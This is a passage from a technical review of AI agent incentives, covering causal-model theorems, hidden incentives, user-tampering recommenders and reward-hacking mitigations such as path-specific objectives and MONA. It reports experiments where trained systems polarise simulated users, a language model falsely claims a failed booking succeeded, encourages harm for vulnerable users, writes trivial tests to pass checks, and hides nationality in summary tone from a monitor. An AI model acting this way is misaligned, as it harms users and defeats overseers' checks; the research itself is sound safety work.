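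In the theorem, someone changes the environment by intervening on its variables, tells the agent about the change, and observes which policy it adopts. The agent must keep its regret below some limit for every change in a very large family. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, these policies are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact if the agent is always optimal, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. The result doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training.

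The original theorem does not apply to the recommender, because it covers only tasks in which the decision does not influence the environment variables that affect utility. Diagnosing an illness from an image is such a task. In its diagram, no environment variable lies between the decision and the utility, so there can be no instrumental control incentive on the environment. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction mainly simplified their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later proved a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

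The recommender shows how such a reconstruction works. Suppose it maximizes expected clicks, and someone tells it that a share a of its users will stay calm whatever they read. Provocative posts now get 2.2 − 1.2·a clicks on average and helpful posts still get 2.0, so the recommender switches to helpful posts when a reaches one sixth. An observer who knows that it maximizes expected clicks, and that provocative posts normally get 0.2 more than helpful ones, can work backwards from the switch. Calming one sixth of the users cancels that lead, so agitation must contribute 0.2 ÷ (1/6) = 1.2 clicks.

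This measurement becomes less precise when the recommender is allowed some regret. With a permitted regret of 0.1, the recommender may switch anywhere between one twelfth and one quarter, so the observer would infer a contribution between 0.8 and 2.4 clicks. With a permitted regret of 0.2, it may show helpful posts all the time. If it does, it never switches, and its choices contain no information about how much agitation contributes. This is also the threshold at which the recommender no longer had to agitate anyone to perform well enough.

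Carey doubts that the theorem makes incentives much easier to analyse in practice. Real systems do not respond well to every possible change in their environment, so they need not contain a complete causal model. Any causal knowledge they have may be spread over millions of weights, where developers cannot easily read it. The theorem also yields only the effects of interventions, which are not always enough to answer the counterfactual question in the definition of an instrumental control incentive.

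Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that follow instructions. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and must succeed at least a certain fraction as often as the best possible agent would. It has to manage this for all goals of up to n steps. Its policy then determines how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If the true probability is P and the agent may fall short of the best success rate by a fraction δ, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

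√( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals by starting on one of them. Since the agent has to be reasonably successful, its choice is evidence of which goal is more likely to succeed, and observing many such choices narrows down the probability.

Suppose the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, so that δ is 0.5, and an action has an even chance of leading to some state. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and at most 0.01 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. So even an agent that often fails must know its environment well if it can handle long enough goals.

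The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the true probability is 1%, the same agent with goals of 101 steps may be wrong by two percentage points, so it could treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent cares only about the immediate next state, even optimal choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and does not randomise its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond these conditions.

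Both theorems take the goal as given. The observer of the recommender knew that it pursued clicks, and the general agent received its goals as instructions. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. A model of the world and a goal determine what to do, a policy and a model of the world can be used to infer a goal, and their theorem shows how to infer the model from the policy and the goal.

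Levine points out that when the goal and the model are both unknown, behaviour cannot determine them without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Suppose a recommender keeps showing provocative posts no matter how many users stay calm. It may be pursuing clicks with a mistaken model in which provocative posts are attractive in themselves and agitation adds nothing. Or it may have a perfectly accurate model of its users and be trying to make them lose sleep. Both explanations fit every choice it makes in that experiment and in its original training.

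Even reading the causal model inside a system directly would not show what the system uses it for. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main theorem, which is that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. A recommender with a model in which agitation adds 1.2 clicks could use that model to get clicks or to keep people calm.

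## Do trained systems pursue the incentives in their training?

Several policies may fit what we know about a task's incentives and a trained system's performance on it. Researchers have therefore built tasks with a known incentive, trained systems on them and measured what the systems learned. Some of these experiments show that the incentive caused the behaviour, while others show only that the two occurred together.

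Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learning algorithm if the algorithm, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise, the incentive is hidden. A trained system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. It may not do so because of limited capacity, too little data or bad luck.

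These definitions concern behaviours, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns a variable. For example, when agitation adds only 0.5 clicks, there is an instrumental control incentive on agitation but no incentive to show provocative posts.

### Hidden incentives

Suppose that agitation takes a day to affect clicks. Provocative posts then get 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 clicks on the day a user sees them, and the agitated user makes another 1.2 clicks the next day, whatever posts appear then. Helpful posts get all their 2.0 clicks on the same day, so a recommender trained to maximise same-day clicks will learn to show them. In the long run, provocative posts would bring 2.2 clicks a day. Maximising total clicks therefore gives an incentive to show provocative posts, but this recommender does not learn to follow it because its training leaves out the next day's clicks.

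A change to the training method can reveal an incentive to increase future clicks. Suppose the company runs 20 such recommenders, each with its own users, and every few days replaces the ones that got the fewest clicks with copies of the ones that got the most. A recommender that happens to keep showing provocative posts gets 2.2 clicks a day, so the company copies it. Each recommender still learns only from same-day clicks, but the company's selection also rewards posts that lead to clicks on later days.

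Krueger and colleagues tested this idea in two tiny environments, which they call unit tests. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns an average reward of 0, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The learning algorithm counts only the immediate reward, so the incentive to cooperate should stay hidden and the agent should defect. In the other test, a system predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict at the next step.

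Systems trained with ordinary learning algorithms almost never pursued the hidden incentives. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20%. With large populations, the systems often pursued these incentives. The reward was the same with and without population-based training, so the training method caused the difference.

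A second comparison supports this. Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so each agent's cooperation benefited the next agent to arrive. Cooperation mostly fell to near the level seen without selection, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A hidden incentive can also be revealed without selection. A Q-learning agent that ignored future rewards learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Such an agent usually repeats its previous choice, so cooperating tends to coincide with a reward of 0 and defecting with −0.5. Similarly, for a recommender that rarely changes its kind of post, provocative posts would coincide with 2.2 clicks and helpful ones with 2.0. But in the runs where the agent cooperated, Krueger and colleagues had given it one invented memory and fixed its first situation. Without this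 contrived start, it always learned to defect.

In the cooperation test, the agent's whole policy is a single number, so the experiment can prove that a training method can reveal an incentive, but it can't measure how often this happens in large systems. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender's objective was to predict clicks, which is easier if users become more alike.

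Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with selection and 20 without, using the same random seeds. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The matched trials show that selection caused the additional change, but they are weaker evidence that it did so because changing users improved accuracy. Moving recommenders between groups of users did not reduce the change, though Krueger and colleagues think this method is unsuitable when the groups become less alike.

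### Changing the reward

A more direct test is to change the reward and keep everything else the same. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) does this with transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. The agent has to identify which of four targets, split into two pairs, is the hidden one. Before answering, it can consult tools that give noisy clues, with a penalty for each use. One tool gives a clue about which pair contains the target, and each of two others helps distinguish the targets within one pair. The first clue is therefore useful partly because it helps the agent choose which tool to consult next. The tools' accuracy and penalties vary between episodes, so the agent can't rely on a fixed routine.

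The task is small enough that the optimal policy can be calculated exactly. Wu and colleagues compared it with a short-sighted policy that chooses each tool as if it had to answer immediately afterwards. In a sample of 256 tasks, where a correct answer was worth at most 1 point, the optimal policy averaged 0.770 points and the short-sighted policy averaged 0.716.

They then trained transformers with the same architecture, for the same amount of training, on different rewards. One reward depended only on the final answer. Another rewarded each tool call by how much it immediately improved the evidence for an answer, minus costs, and gave no credit for later progress. A third also gave rewards at every step, but these step rewards added up to the same total whatever the agent did, so the planner's policy remained optimal.

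The table gives the distance between each trained policy and each of the two calculated ones. A distance of 0 means two policies choose every action with the same probability, and 1 means they never choose the same action. The last two columns cover 1,024 situations in which the planner and the short-sighted policy clearly prefer different actions.

| Reward | Distance from planner | Distance from short-sighted policy | Chose planner's action | Chose short-sighted action |
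|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.043 | 0.182 | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Immediate progress only | 0.219 | 0.047 | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Final answer plus neutral step payments | 0.046 | 0.184 | 87.9% | 8.8% |

Whether the agent was short-sighted depended on which actions the reward favoured over the whole episode. The third reward shows that rewarding the agent at every step was not enough to make it short-sighted.

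Wu and colleagues also varied the reward gradually, by changing how much credit an action received for progress at later steps. With a credit of 0.5, the value of progress halves with each step into the future. Under this reward, the short-sighted policy's choices are optimal at a credit of 0 and the planner's at a credit of 1. The second column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of the 1,024 situations in which the reward strictly favoured the planner's action.

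| Credit for later progress | Reward favours planner's action | Trained policy chose planner's action | Trained policy chose short-sighted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 9.1% | 87.3% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 21.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 49.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 76.7% | 17.5% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 87.8% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 87.9% | 8.8% |

This is strong evidence that the reward caused the behaviour, because changing a single number shifted the policy by about as much as it shifted the optimum. However, even with full credit for later progress, the trained policy still chose a different action from the planner in about 12% of these situations, which the researchers had selected for being revealing.

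Wu and colleagues estimated each target's probability from the networks' internal activity. The estimates were about equally accurate for the policy trained on the final answer and the one trained on immediate progress, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference between the policies. When the number of remaining tool calls rose from two to four and everything else stayed the same, the planner's choice probabilities shifted by 0.204, on the same scale as the distances above. Those of the policy trained on the final answer shifted by 0.187, but those of the policy trained on immediate progress shifted by only 0.021.

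Training on the final answer therefore produced a policy that takes into account what a step makes possible later. A policy needs this ability in order to use one thing as a means to another, though the task itself is harmless. Rewarding immediate progress hid the incentive to plan ahead, much as rewarding same-day clicks hides the incentive to agitate users.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to test whether the result holds for a pretrained language model. They described the tools and their probabilities in words and let the model choose from a list of actions. After training on the final answer, the model was closer to the planner (a distance of 0.131) than to the short-sighted policy (0.191). After training on immediate progress, it was closer to the short-sighted policy (0.114) than to the planner (0.268). Rewording the tasks did not change which policy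 was closer.

The effect had the same direction in a pretrained model, but the model trained on the final answer was only 0.06 closer to the planner than to the short-sighted policy, compared with 0.139 for the small transformer. Today's leading models are far larger and often work on tasks where nobody can list the possible actions or calculate the best policy. The experiment gives no reason to expect such a close match in those settings.

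### Influencing users to earn reward

In the tool task, the agent's choices affected only what it found out, but recommenders and chatbots can also change the people whose reactions determine their reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal influence diagram of this problem for recommenders. A path leads from a recommendation through the user's later preferences to later clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on those preferences.

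A recommender could gain by changing users' preferences without its learned policy exploiting this. Under one definition, a policy exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something that a policy learned by the same process would not have recommended if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This causal definition is quite broad, because even a recommender whose policy isn't aimed at polarising anyone might make different recommendations to users who had become polarised.

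Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated users. It recommended 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Seeing posts from the opposite side made users click more often on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of polarisation on social media, which it greatly simplifies.

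The recommender learned a policy with roughly three phases. For about the first quarter of the recommendations, it identified the user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts in the second half, and did the reverse with right-wing users. For a strongly left-wing user, each right-wing post initially loses about 0.3 clicks. Accepting this loss makes sense if the post increases later clicks, so the polarisation looks like a means of getting more clicks and not a side effect.

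In the simulation, recommendations could not polarise centrist users, and the same recommender mostly showed them what they already liked. The comparison with other users supports a causal reading, though centrists also started with different preferences. Applying the definition fully would require retraining the recommender on users who start with the same preferences as the non-centrists but whom posts cannot polarise.

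A much simpler policy earned nearly as much reward and did less harm. It picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then always used the source with the most clicks per post so far. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the Q-learning recommender several times, it consistently learned to polarise users, so the existence of this alternative wasn't enough to prevent the harm. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the optimal policy, so the result doesn't show whether a large neural network would find the same strategy.

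In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a similar incentive in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all their test situations. Language models simulated the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model using the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

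| Situation | What improved the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users want to do something harmful | Encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking tool fails, unseen by the user | Not mentioning the error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to discourage the user from booking |
| Users are unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good time | To leave out the risks |
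| Users ask political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Whether the harm to users was a means to a good rating depended on the situation. When users were unsure, the model's advice affected what they did, and acting harmfully led to better ratings later in the conversation, so the harmful act lay on a path to the reward. When users already wanted to do something harmful, the conversation ended after one reply, and the rating depended only on that reply. The model's encouragement was a means to a good rating, but anything the user went on to do would have been a side effect. Both situations included drinking, smoking and gambling, so the same harm could be a means in one and a side effect in the other.

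Williams and colleagues then divided the users who wanted to do something harmful into two kinds. Those who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, and the others did not. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It treated two users differently when only their described character traits differed. The result did not depend on telling the model that some users were gullible.

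This comparison is good evidence that the feedback caused the behaviour, because the same model, in the same training run, learned to cause harm only where ratings rewarded it. The comparison also shows that an incentive can matter even if it arises only rarely. The way the researchers chose examples may have contributed to this. If they took the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations pooled together, users who accounted for 2% of conversations could have supplied almost a third of the good examples.

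To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One would expect this if the lie was a means to good ratings, because the filter blocked one way of getting them without changing how conversations were rated. Adding safety examples was also not very effective, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

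When the researchers let the model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so its explanations did not clearly reveal the incentive. They could not establish whether this reasoning actually produced its answers. The result fits Turner's point that reward can strengthen a behaviour without making the system aim at reward. We can conclude that the ratings shaped the policy, but not that the model learned to aim for good ratings.

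Other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained this way, so the effect is not limited to one small model. However, no real people took part, so the experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes this limitation less important, because a small minority of such users may be enough to produce the effect.

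### Incentives that systems did not pursue

An incentive may have no effect if the system never tries the behaviour it rewards. Williams and colleagues relied on random variation in the model's replies to discover better-rated ones. The best-rated replies often contradicted the model's safety training, and the researchers were surprised by how quickly the model found them.

A system that plans over many replies can influence a user now to get better ratings later. Williams and colleagues ran exploratory experiments with conversations of up to ten steps, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long tasks improve. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a system trained with a better algorithm would influence users in this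 way.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* tested a different kind of incentive, which existed only in the prompt. The experiment used 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and finding facts in documents, with answers that a program could check. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half used a prompt stating that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. A small DeepSeek model succeeded 90.0% of the time under the neutral prompt and 86.7% under the bonus prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

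The test could not have detected a modest improvement. Success rates were already at or near 100% on three of the four kinds of task, so almost all the room for improvement was in 15 scheduling tasks, where the model succeeded 60% of the time with the neutral prompt and 53% with the bonus prompt. The bonus prompt also gave the model a reason to claim success falsely, but it led to false claims in at most 1.7% of runs. These short tasks with one-off answers offer less opportunity for deception than long projects in which an agent reports on its own work.

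Success rose to 100% in another condition, where the more valuable tasks went to a larger model with more room to reason and any failed task got a second attempt. The paper describes this allocation as part of an incentive system, but the experiment can't show whether the models responded to incentives or whether a stronger model with a second attempt simply solved more tasks. The paper's much longer simulation can't settle this either, because its agents choose their effort by maximising a utility that the simulation specifies.

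The prompt experiment did not train any models, and the promised bonus did not change any reward. By Krueger and colleagues' definitions, there was therefore no incentive in a training objective for the models to pursue or ignore. A model could ignore every promise in its prompts and still flatter users because its training had rewarded flattery with good ratings.

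## If the incentive is removed, does the trained policy stop causing the harm?

Developers can test whether an incentive in training shaped a behaviour by removing the incentive, training again and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. Researchers have done this either by no longer rewarding a system for what it gains through a particular variable, such as users' agitation, or by no longer rewarding it for what its actions make possible at later steps.

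### Giving no credit for agitation

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a variable delicate if it is hard to say which of its values are good and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Users' political beliefs are an example. Anyone rewarding a recommender for its effect on these beliefs would have to decide which beliefs users should have. A path-specific objective avoids that decision because it gives the recommender no credit for clicks gained by changing beliefs.

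In the running example, the delicate variable is agitation, and the method has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, here showing helpful posts.
2. Work out what users' mood would be under the baseline, which gives O = 0.
3. For each kind of post, calculate the clicks it would get if users had this mood, while everything else followed from the post they actually saw.
4. Train the recommender on these calculated clicks.

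The third step replaces the utility with the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The baseline mood doesn't depend on what the recommender does, so the new objective has no path from the decision through agitation to utility. The soundness theorem then implies that there is no incentive on agitation.

| Posts | Actual clicks | Clicks with agitation fixed at 0 |
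|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Provocative (h = 1.3) | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Provocative, if h were 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

With the original numbers, an optimal recommender switches to helpful posts and the harm stops, though the recommender loses 0.2 clicks per user per day. If provocative posts earned 2.4 clicks on their own merits, they would still be worth 2.1 and the recommender would keep showing them. The incentive on agitation would be gone, but users would be just as agitated as before, now as a side effect.

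Comparing 1.0 or 2.1 with 2.0 is the same test that the subtractive definition of intent uses. So in this example, retraining an optimal recommender ends the harm if agitation was a means in that sense, but not if it was a side effect. An instrumental control incentive alone does not distinguish the two cases, because the original problem has one on agitation in both.

### What happened in the experiments

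Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tried the method in a tiny simulated world. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path. The agent can take a long path and earn 1 point, or push the person into a river, take the short path and earn 10. The delicate variable is the person's position. The path-specific objective calculates reward as if the person were always on the path, so the short path earns nothing, however the agent might clear it.

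| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average with 11 points deducted for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The deduction in the last column was used only for evaluation, not training. The agent in the bottom row sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short path, because the objective removes the reason to cause the harm but not the reason to exploit a harm that has already happened. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt think designers often want this.

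Removing a recommender's incentive to influence users' mood may not stop the harm. Suppose that agitation adds clicks only to provocative posts, and that an earlier system has left users agitated. If designers calculate the recommender's reward as if users' mood will stay as it is now, provocative posts are worth 2.2 clicks and helpful ones 2.0. The recommender then has no incentive to keep users agitated, but it will still do so because it will choose provocative posts. Calculating the reward with the mood users would have after seeing helpful posts would avoid this.

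The larger experiment used the news simulation from Krueger and colleagues, in which selecting the best of many recommenders had increased the recommenders' influence on users' interests. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt changed only the score used for this selection, to give no credit for clicks gained by changing interests. In the three baselines they tried, interests stayed at their starting values, developed as they would under a recommender that chose at random, or followed a simple assumed rule in which each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive.

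Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Users' loyalty to the service, which the researchers had not treated as delicate, changed about as much as before. Because only the selection score differed, these results are good evidence that the incentive had caused part of the drift. The calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

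But users' interests still drifted. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' method of moving recommenders between groups of users slowed the drift at first. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and interests then drifted further than with no countermeasure.

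Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. Stability is hard to prove, though one counterexample is enough to disprove it. A user's beliefs might withstand random posts but still be unstable if the posts the user finds most interesting also happen to be radicalising.

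### What designers must know

The recommender redesign in *Agent Incentives*, which rewards clicks predicted from users' original opinions instead of actual clicks, works on the same principle. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it selects posts the user would like. To keep the effects of earlier posts out of the predictions, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. This could be difficult in practice, because a service that collects data on only one post per user learns very little about each of them.

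The AI safety researchers Armstrong and Gorman (2021), whom Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cite, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a system may systematically influence a variable even without an incentive to control it, when the variable shares information with the utility. In the running example, a model trained on past clicks may attribute the extra 1.2 clicks to lost sleep, which always accompanies agitation. If designers then fix agitation at 0, provocative posts still score 1.3 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 2.2, so the recommender chooses them and behaves exactly like a system that agitates people for clicks, even though its objective ignores agitation.

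A partly mistaken model can be good enough. If it attributes a share q of the effect to lost sleep, provocative posts score 1.0 + 1.2·q, which exceeds 2.0 only when q is above five sixths. Designers could also fix sleep at its baseline value, but the recommender can't usefully respond to variables they fix, and they may not think of every stand-in for agitation. A better remedy is to find out how calm people react to provocative posts, for example by calming some users. Data from only the few users who stay calm anyway may not show how others would react if they were calm.

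Everitt and colleagues state that instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects, which partly answers the objection. This defends the definition but not the redesign, which was supposed to protect users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept that the problem limits their method, and they consider side effects that the objective indirectly encourages to be an important topic for further work.

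When a system makes a series of decisions, even perfect experiments may not be enough to calculate the objective. Suppose today's post affects whether a user comes back tomorrow, and coming back leads both to more clicks and to seeing more posts that affect opinions. We then need to know whether the user comes back after the actual post (to calculate the clicks) and whether the same user would have come back after the baseline post (to calculate the baseline opinions). No experiment can observe both outcomes for one person, but a simulation can if it is run twice with the same random factors, once with each post.

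Designers can still use an estimated baseline. As long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's decision, even indirectly, there is no path through the delicate variable, so there is no incentive to control it, however inaccurate the estimate is. An inaccurate estimate may lead to worse recommendations or more side effects. Designers also need some way to observe the delicate variable, which is difficult for beliefs and moods, and they have to decide which influences on people are acceptable.

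### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a method that doesn't require designers to name the delicate variable. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using several steps that only work together.

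Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical criterion to explain why this should work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from an action through all later states to later rewards, so the diagram admits an incentive to control each of those states. Under MONA, the action's credit does not depend on later states or rewards, so those incentives disappear. The incentive to influence the approval itself remains, so a system could still learn to make a bad action look good to the person who rates it.

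They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards at each step.

| Task | Learned with ordinary training | Learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Trivial tests and a program that passes only those | More varied tests and better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | To hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone | To decide without using nationality |
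| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the programming task, the tests were rated on correctness but not on how much they tested. On a list-sorting problem, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It received a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

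In the invented loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA came close to this limit, and the model trained the ordinary way exceeded it. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. Nationality therefore affected the ordinary model's decisions, although its summaries almost never mentioned it.

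*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from DeepMind's released data for the camera task, which was a small grid world. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while with MONA the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

These results could also be explained if MONA merely kept the agent from discovering the trick with the camera. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took an agent that already cheated every time and continued its training with MONA. It stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as an agent starting from scratch. The agent already knew the trick, so its behaviour changed because MONA removed the credit.

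Not every environment allowed such a comparison. In one, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents trained in the ordinary way tried several forms of collusion but never settled on one. Both ordinary training and MONA ended with competitive bidding, so there was no harm for MONA to prevent.

### When approval brings the incentive back

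MONA's effect depends on where the approval comes from. In the version of the recommender where agitation increases clicks a day later, helpful posts score 2.0 clicks under short-sighted training and provocative posts score 1.0. If the overseer adds approval equal to the 1.2 extra clicks that agitation brings the next day, provocative posts score 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 and become the better choice again. The same happens if the overseer bases approval on skilled forecasters' predictions of clicks, because the forecasters will foresee the extra 1.2.

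Farquhar and colleagues observed this effect in the loan task. They let a separate, unchanging copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and this influenced the copy's decisions. They therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

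The drawback is that the system will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to understand. The researchers give the example of a famous move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They prove that MONA would find an optimal policy if the overseer's approval were perfect, but real overseers are imperfect. In 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

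Intermediate versions of the grid world experiment used a training horizon of a few steps. A longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when approval was unreliable, but it also made cheating more likely. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the horizon could be longer before the agent learned to block it. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest harmful plan takes.

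Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with approval from a trained classifier, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the result to too little training, which lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into the hole has had little opportunity to learn to cheat, so we can't tell from this run whether learned approval is safe.

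### Harm that the policy causes for other reasons

Suppose we continue training the three recommenders that show the same provocative posts in pursuit of clicks, lost sleep and complaints respectively, but with agitation fixed at 0. Helpful posts now earn more reward than provocative ones, whatever the recommender is pursuing, so training weakens the tendency to show provocative posts in all three. If the harm stops, we can conclude that the reward gained through agitation had kept the behaviour in place, but not that the recommender had been agitating people to get clicks.

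Retraining may also leave the old goal intact if pursuing it doesn't reduce reward during retraining. If provocative posts are available only on days with upsetting news, and no such day occurs during retraining, the recommender that pursues lost sleep is never trained to stop showing them. It could behave as it did before on the next such day.

Earlier training can also affect whether the harm stops. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality in its summary. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone, so the penalty was not necessary for the concealment. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, and that this limited what it tried.

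Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. If developers have given a model a lasting character by other means, it may pursue reward hacks that MONA training never encouraged. Even without such a character, a short-sighted agent may happen to take the first step of a harmful plan because that step looks good by itself, and then find the next step rewarding too. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for harmful plans, but it means they cannot prove that MONA rules such plans out.

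Most of these experiments trained new policies from scratch, with and without the incentive. They show what each training method tends to produce, which helps developers choose between methods. They are less informative about an existing policy, because retraining produces a different policy. Finding out why an existing policy causes a harm requires changing its situation without changing the policy.

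## How can a trained policy be tested for using a harm as a means?

To find out why an existing recommender agitates its users, we can leave the recommender unchanged and arrange for users to be agitated whatever it shows them. If it then stops showing provocative posts, agitation was part of its reason for showing them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses this idea to define behavioural intention. Its simplest example is Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow and would stop if they were going to grow anyway.

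### Guaranteeing the outcome

The definition treats a system as a rule that maps each altered version of its environment to the policy the system would adopt there. A tester chooses some outcomes, fixes them at the values they have under the system's normal policy π, and checks whether the system adopts a different policy. If it does, and fixing only some of these outcomes would not have changed the policy, the system behaviourally intends all of them. As in the belief-based definition, the tester need not fix an outcome under every setting of the unmodelled factors.

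This definition does not use utility, so the tester does not need to know what the system pursues. Belief-based intention, by contrast, is defined by comparing utilities in the agent's own model of the world. The paper proves that the two coincide if the system adopts an optimal policy after every intervention and follows π instead of an alternative only if π gets strictly more utility.

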